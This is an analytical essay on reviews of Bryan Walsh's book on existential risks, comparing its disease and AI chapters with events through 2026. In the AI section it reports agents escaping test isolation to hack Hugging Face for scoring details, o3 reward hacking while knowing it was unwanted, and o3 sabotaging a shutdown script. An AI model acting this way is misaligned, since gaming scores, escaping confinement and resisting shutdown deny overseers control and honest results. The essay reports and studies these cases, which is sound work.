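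Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review, found the style "by turns inviting and slightly irksome". He thought Walsh's travel details, such as the state of a rental car's air conditioning, were distracting in a book about thermonuclear annihilation. He also criticized the prose, pointing out that a shock wave can only expand outward. More broadly, he complained that disaster books, like cheesy horror films, try to alarm and reassure at the same time, with experts who describe a monstrous threat and then play it down. Donoghue makes a scientific error of his own when he writes that supervolcanoes have "exterminated all life on Earth before", since no eruption has done so.

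The shorter notices were mostly favourable. Amy Brady, in the newsletter Shelf Awareness, called the book "breezily written but deeply researched". San Francisco Book Review's reviewer (2019) gave it four stars out of five and described it as "a bit of a nightmare factory" but necessary reading. *Here Are the 11 New Books You Should Read in August* (Gutterman, 2019) recommended it to readers of *Time* four weeks before publication. This recommendation is weak evidence of the book's quality, because the entry only describes the book and Walsh had spent most of his career at the magazine. *Nature* included it in a round-up of five science books on 28 August, and *The Washington Post* covered it the next day.

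### Was it alarmist, and did it offer solutions?

None of these reviewers quite accused Walsh of alarmism, and the one at Publishers Weekly warned that readers who wanted gloom would be disappointed. But an interviewer for International Policy Digest suggested that some people might dismiss the book as alarmist. Walsh replied that he makes it clear that most of the risks are very unlikely, especially in our lifetimes. He added that dealing early with the dangers of biotechnology and AI would give people a much better chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

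The book mostly supports his reply. He thinks climate change is unlikely to become an existential threat, and doubts that a natural disease could wipe us out. The AI chapter is the main exception. Once Walsh assumes a superintelligence exists, he writes as if it would certainly escape and defeat us, though his arguments show only that it might.

The complaint about solutions is harder to dismiss. Walsh proposes specific measures, including worldwide volcano monitoring, practice at deflecting asteroids, carbon removal research and food that grows in the dark, but these mostly address natural threats, the climate and the aftermath of a catastrophe. He offers little on biotechnology, his greatest worry for the years ahead, beyond safety rules that biologists were still writing, and his proposal for AI is a goal that nobody knew how to program.

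The two trade reviewers may therefore have been reacting to different parts of the book. Kirkus Reviews singled out the advice on survival, while Publishers Weekly discussed AI and biotechnology as "dual-use technologies" that could either benefit people or wipe them out. Walsh also told International Policy Digest that preparing for existential risks involves many of the same steps as preparing for smaller eruptions, outbreaks and conflicts. This overlap helps with food stocks and disease surveillance, but not much with a superintelligence, which has no common, milder version to practise on.

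### How reviewers treated the AI chapter

General reviewers said little about AI. Kirkus and Gutterman did not mention it, Brady only listed it, and the San Francisco Book Review came no closer than "technology run amok". Plantz named six of Walsh's eight threats as the greatest risks in the book, leaving out AI and aliens. Publishers Weekly gave AI the most attention, naming it in the first sentence of its review.

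Donoghue discussed the chapter but got its argument backwards. He summarized the experts' reassurances as saying that AI might have nightmarish powers but "wouldn't be so rude as to actually use them", whereas Walsh argues that an AI could harm us without any ill will. Donoghue then asked whether most of the book's dangers were just thought experiments.

When Carrie Compton interviewed Walsh for Princeton Alumni Weekly, she told him that she had started the AI chapter thinking the threat was smaller than he believed. Walsh partly agreed, saying he knew the other dangers in the book were real but could not be sure about AGI.

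Short reviews of a book about eight threats have to leave things out, so a missing mention of AI is only weak evidence of what a reviewer believed. None of these reviewers challenged a step in Walsh's argument, such as the fast takeoff or the AI's escape from its box, which is more telling. They could apparently treat AI as optional in a book about extinction, though some specialists already ranked it as the greatest threat. In *The Precipice*, published seven months after Walsh's book, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 1 in 10, his highest figure for any single threat.

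### The disease chapter and COVID-19

Donoghue thought the disease chapter was one of the most engaging, because it dealt with a tangible threat that people had always fought. He quoted Walsh's line that epidemics were once mass killers "on a scale we can't begin to imagine today". The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, less than seven months after the book came out.

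Walsh had described this kind of event quite well. In the Princeton interview, he listed SARS, new kinds of avian flu, the 2009 flu pandemic, Zika and the recent Ebola outbreaks as signs that new diseases would keep coming. He said the next might arise in Central Africa or parts of Asia and spread by air. He gave no date or probability, so this was a warning rather than a forecast. The worst cases raised in the interview were smallpox and a "super-flu", although Walsh had reported on SARS, which is caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus.

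The title of KERA's radio interview *Why You Should Fear Volcanoes More Than Ebola* (18 October 2019) is defensible as a comparison with Ebola, but it looks unfortunate after the COVID-19 pandemic. By the long-run averages in Walsh's volcano piece, supereruptions kill up to 17,000 people a year, while the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, by far the largest, killed about 11,300 in total. But the World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, a toll that supereruptions would take almost 900 years to reach even at Walsh's highest rate.

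Walsh's view that natural diseases are unlikely to cause extinction has held up better. The pandemic's toll in those two years was about 0.2 percent of the world's population, though one pandemic is weak evidence of how bad a natural disease could be.

COVID-19 exposed a weakness in Walsh's argument that evolution tends to make natural diseases milder. People often pass on the virus before they feel ill, and those who die usually do so weeks later, so their deaths do little to slow its spread. The Delta variant, which spread around the world in 2021, was both more contagious than the earlier Alpha variant and more likely to put people in hospital.

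A better reason to expect survival is that humans are numerous and live almost everywhere. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly survey, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in all the environments we inhabit and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A virus that infected 99 percent of the people alive in 2019 and killed 99 percent of those infected would have left about 150 million survivors.

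This obstacle also applies to the engineered viruses that Walsh fears more. To cause extinction, even a highly contagious and deadly virus would have to reach isolated communities and people hiding from it. Engineering makes that more plausible, since a designer could aim for a long symptomless period or release several viruses at once. The 150 million might also fail to rebuild civilisation, which would still count as an existential catastrophe. Like Walsh, Ord ranks engineered pandemics above natural ones. In *The Precipice*, he estimates the risk this century at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones, though these are personal judgements, not calculations from data.

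### What Walsh said once the pandemic had begun

In *The pandemic highlights the man-made disasters to come*, published by Axios on 14 March 2020, Walsh called the pandemic "entirely foreseeable" and accused the United States of dismantling some of its defences. He argued that a disaster's death toll depends at least as much on preparation, response and wealth as on its strength. In 2010, for example, an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed at least 220,000 people in Haiti, while a far stronger one a month later killed fewer than 600 in Chile. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of preparation, because the Haitian earthquake struck close to the crowded capital and the Chilean one began offshore.

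Walsh also reported the worst-case projections of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which up to 214 million Americans would catch the virus and 1.7 million would die if nobody tried to slow it. He expected social distancing to "almost surely bend that curve". Social distancing did slow the spread, but the country still recorded more than 1.1 million deaths by 2023, even though vaccines arrived at the end of 2020.

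Axios published Walsh's *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* on 25 March 2020. The article is mainly about Ord's *The Precipice* and reports Ord's judgement that COVID-19 was not a plausible existential threat. Walsh mentions his own book only indirectly, when he says that writing about the end of the world can be depressing, and he doesn't mention that Hachette Books published both books. Ord says that people learn mostly by trial and error, which works only while they can "still feel the sting of the last error". He says the political will to pay for defences fades after a few elections or a generation. Walsh adds that we may not get the chance to learn from a mistake with an existential risk, so we should learn what we can from the pandemic.

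In *Learning from disaster*, a Freethink interview from early in the pandemic, Walsh said that COVID-19 would not rank with the plague or even the 1918 flu in its effect on people. He was right by share of the population killed, since common estimates put the 1918 toll at about 50 million, or nearly 3 percent of the 1.8 billion people then alive.

The interviewer asked why people had failed to prepare for something they had lived through before. The question was a problem for the book, which blames much of our neglect of existential risks on lack of experience. Walsh answered that nobody had seen a pandemic on this scale for a century, and that the 2009 flu hadn't seemed very bad. People in Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan remembered SARS, and he thought this was why they began wearing masks sooner and their governments acted quickly. But the United States had been able to watch the outbreak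 in China for weeks, and he called its unwillingness to believe that the virus would keep spreading "bonkers".

To prepare for the next pandemic, Walsh proposed an Apollo-style project to develop a universal flu vaccine. He also proposed an intelligence service that would look for disease outbreaks and try to stop them early, with the same priority that governments give to catastrophic terrorism. In the same interview, he pointed out that most government plans had assumed the next pandemic would be flu, and a flu vaccine would have done nothing against COVID-19. Such a vaccine could still save many lives in a future flu pandemic, but the intelligence service better fits his advice to build defences that don't depend on guessing the threat correctly.

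## The AI chapter compared with events from 2020 to 2026

Walsh's disease chapter could be checked against COVID-19 within seven months of the book's publication. His AI chapter took longer to test because the general-purpose systems he worried about did not exist in 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2026 much of what Walsh said about the near future could be checked. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so his claims about what one would do are still untested.

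### The dates

Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI in 2029 was among the boldest Walsh collected, but some specialists now think it was slightly late. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. The update reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a great deal. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Such an AI would be close to a superintelligence, which Kurzweil expected in 2045 and Masayoshi Son in 2047.

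These forecasts are unstable. Before the update, the author who expected the automated researcher soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group's forecast depends mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. But even if the forecasts are wrong by several years, they will be closer to Kurzweil's prediction than to 2040, the median answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

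Andrew Ng's joke comparing AI risk to overpopulation on Mars has aged worst. Walsh took it to mean that neither problem would need attention soon, but AI companies now employ whole teams to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. Some sceptics remain. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* disputes the industry's expectation of AGI by 2030 or sooner, and says AI firms are "not very close" to a system that could threaten us. But it concedes more than Ng did, accepting that AI companies will eventually have to deal with existential risk if they want to build such systems.

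Walsh did fairly well on timing because he refused to choose a date. He complained that experts who thought superintelligence was far off often talked as if it would never come. He also repeated a Silicon Valley saying that people overestimate what they can do in three years and underestimate what they can do in ten. ChatGPT was released three years and three months after the book, just past the shorter of those two periods.

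### Alexa, driverless cars and the chess program

Walsh gave several reasons to think AGI might be out of reach. One was the state of consumer AI. He wrote that anyone who lived with Amazon's Alexa or tried to use Siri knew it was at best a work in progress. That was fair in 2019. In 2025 Amazon rebuilt Alexa around large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. By that October, ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users.

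He also told Princeton Alumni Weekly that if machines could have general intelligence, self-driving cars would be arriving faster. They did arrive slowly. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Its rival Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, but only in six American metropolitan areas.

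But slow progress on driverless cars turned out to be a poor guide to progress on general intelligence. In March 2023, when the public could hail a driverless car in only a handful of cities, OpenAI released GPT-4, which could pass law exams and write working programs. I think the main reason for the difference is that a chatbot can be useful even if it is often wrong, whereas a company can't remove the driver until the car is right almost every time.

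Walsh's best example was a chess program that couldn't say why it was playing chess and would keep playing if someone set the room on fire. He said it could not generalise its skills as even his two-year-old son could. A general-purpose model in 2026 can discuss why people play chess, and with a camera and a phone line it could call the fire brigade. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) argues that this breadth is enough to count as AGI. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *7th January 2026*, Sloan points out that developers trained AlphaGo and other landmark systems each for a single purpose, while training language models produced abilities far beyond predicting text.

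Sloan's definition is looser than the usual one, which requires the full range of human abilities. The ARC-AGI-3 test gives some idea of the remaining gap. It puts an AI into small game-like environments without instructions, so the AI has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

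Walsh suggested that generalising to new situations might require something only biology can supply. A rise from under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months makes that hard to believe, although the model's score still depends on software that people build around it, which a child doesn't need.

### Self-improvement without a sudden leap

AlphaGo Zero was a poor example of self-improvement because it never changed its own design. A much better example now exists at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up comes from AI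 helping with the research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The estimate also covers only tasks with a clear definition of success, where AI tends to do best. If it is roughly right, AI is now helping to design better AI, which is the central idea of Yudkowsky's seed AI.

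The process METR measured, however, doesn't look much like the event Walsh described. He imagined a single program leaping past human ability and catching its creators "fatally off guard". METR measured researchers at a company using each model to help build the next, slowly enough for an outside group to study the process and publish a report. Governments and the public have had the chance to get used to a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last.

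Progress that starts gradually could still become very fast later. If each redesign took half as long as the one before, someone looking at the first two would see only that progress had doubled in speed. A one-off gain from better tools would look the same at that point. We can't tell from METR's estimate which of these is happening, and finding out will take more measurements over a longer period.

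Sam Altman has described a version in between. Walsh's chapter introduces him as a venture capitalist and quotes him calling AI "the most important problem in the world", though he was already running OpenAI when the book came out. In 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started", but he called it gentle. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* explains that he expects AI to improve research, leading to better AI and to robots that build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. Data centres and robots take time to build, so a loop that depends on them should be slower than one that runs entirely in software. However, Altman also has a product to sell, which gives him a reason to choose a word that reassures a worried public.

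In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which they still call "normal". They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, which Walsh did when he called an encounter between people and a superintelligence "evolution in action" and compared it to a fist squashing a mosquito. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They may well be right about that even if METR is right about Anthropic, since a laboratory can speed up long before hospitals and law firms do. But Walsh's fast takeoff would happen inside a laboratory, so slow change elsewhere wouldn't prevent it.

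### The box that companies left open

Walsh expected developers to box a seed AI, much as medical researchers isolate a very dangerous virus. Instead, companies connected their models to the internet almost at once. Microsoft connected an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web browser the following month. Customers wanted models that could look things up, and companies competed to sell them, so no model had to blackmail or flatter an operator to get online.

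These early models were nowhere near superintelligent, so connecting them did not break any rule Walsh had proposed. Public use also revealed faults that developers would probably have missed in a laboratory. But connecting the early models meant that the companies never got into the habit of confinement, and their customers have since come to depend on models that can read email and run programs.

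Developers still isolate models for some tests, but in July 2026 this failed while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

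The break-in supports Walsh's view that a box is unreliable, although these agents used hacking rather than the psychological manipulation he had imagined. It doesn't support his claim that there would be "no stopping" an AI once it got online. The agents did not take over the internet, and METR published its findings the next month. A more capable group of agents might be harder to stop.

### Cheating, and knowing that it is cheating

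As far as METR could tell, the agents attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. The attack resembles the boat race that Walsh described, in which an AI circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished. In both cases, an AI pursued a score in a way its developers did not intend, but the boat-racing AI could act only inside its game.

METR had already measured how often a single model cheats. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that this might be because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program run faster, but instead it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and submitted that.

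METR afterwards asked o3 ten times whether the user had wanted this sort of solution, and it answered no every time. Walsh's claim that we can't expect even a superintelligence to know what we mean now looks wrong. Bostrom's version, in which an AI understands our intentions but doesn't act on them, fits o3's behavior much better.

Researchers have also begun to test Walsh's claim about the off switch. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. Without any instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the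 problems, and the sabotage stopped. Walsh thought any AI with a goal would stop you from unplugging it. These experiments suggest that some models will resist shutdown if they prioritise finishing the task, and that, at least in a simple test, people can prevent this by telling them that allowing shutdown matters more.

### Ethics that nobody programmed in

Walsh thought engineers would have to write ethics into the machine, one dilemma at a time. "Are you going to count on computer guys to program that in?" he asked on the Princeton podcast.

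Carmakers went ahead without settling the trolley problem and concentrated on avoiding situations in which a car has to choose whom to hit. Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo cars and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same places. The study was done for Waymo itself, but a difference that large matters far more to pedestrians than how a car would resolve a rare dilemma.

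Developers of language models don't write the ethics in by hand either. A model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which adjusts the numbers inside the network until the model tends to behave as they want. They may also write principles in ordinary language and train the model on those, but no line of code contains a rule about honesty. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Nate Soares discusses what it means that AIs are "grown" and not "crafted". City Journal's *Something Like Fire* quotes the AI scientist Sam Bowman, who says that anyone who looks inside ChatGPT sees only millions of numbers changing and has "no idea what any of it means".

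This partly answers Allison Duettmann's worry, in Walsh's chapter, that an AI would share no intuition or history with us. A model trained on much of what people have written can describe our moral intuitions quite well. It is harder to get the model to act on them in situations its training did not cover.

Anthropic's researchers have had some success with this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI might misbehave. When they trained a model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though advising someone is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases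 like those in the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

Jack Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and his colleagues found one kind of training that generalized and another that didn't, while Lindsey is describing what usually happens. Both also count against Walsh's picture of engineers entering the right answer to one dilemma after another, since training on particular cases was the method that didn't generalize. But Walsh's broader point, that putting values into an AI may be harder than choosing them, still describes the problem Anthropic is working on.

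### Walsh's own view since the book

Walsh spent most of 2020 and 2021 at Axios as its future correspondent. *Axios correspondent Walsh departs* (Ahmed, 2021) lists AI among the many subjects he covered there and mentions his twice-weekly newsletter. In FUTUREPROOF.'s *What Keeps a Future Correspondent Up at Night*, a podcast from those years, he discussed AI in medicine, automation, and the danger that text-generating models would spread disinformation, all more immediate concerns than superintelligence. He left for Vox in December 2021 and came to edit Future Perfect, its section on the world's most important problems and how to solve them.

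In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the host of Path to Zero's *Climate Week Special with Vox's Future Perfect Editor Bryan Walsh* asked Walsh which existential threat was biggest. He named nuclear war for the present and engineered pandemics for the future, and added supervolcanoes as an overlooked background risk. He didn't mention AI. He had given much the same ranking in 2019, so this isn't a sign that he had changed his mind. He also said that Future Perfect checks its predictions every year and gets perhaps 50 to 70 percent of them right.

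Walsh's clearest later statement is his Vox article *The doomers are wrong about humanity's future*, published in March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released. He writes that the biggest danger is that we will stop believing in progress, not that "AI will rise up and overthrow us all". He argues that progress creates new problems and then usually solves them. In 1898, for example, the chemist William Crookes warned that Britain would run short of food unless someone learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Two German scientists managed it less than 20 years later. Fertiliser made this way now helps to feed about half the world, but it also pollutes rivers and seas, a problem Walsh expects better farming methods to fix.

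The essay's tone is very different from that of the chapter, which compares humanity to a mosquito. It is less clear that Walsh has changed his view, because he still says that we need protection from the existential threats we have created. But the argument from progress works only if people have time to notice a problem and correct it, as they did with fertiliser. In the book, Walsh feared AI because a fast takeoff would leave no such time, and in his March 2020 Axios article he warned that we may not get to learn from a mistake with an existential risk. He doesn't explain in the essay why AI should now follow the usual pattern.

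Not all of his colleagues at Vox shared his emphasis. Vox's *Against doomerism* (2023), the introduction to the series, names AI first among the subjects that offer "plenty of reason to be optimistic", but the same series included Sigal Samuel's case for slowing AI down. Walsh's letter to readers a year later, *Five stories on how AI is reshaping* (2024), noncommittally calls AI part of the future "for better and for worse". He does not seem to have revisited the chapter's argument in detail or said whether he still thinks that controlling a superintelligence is "almost out of the question".
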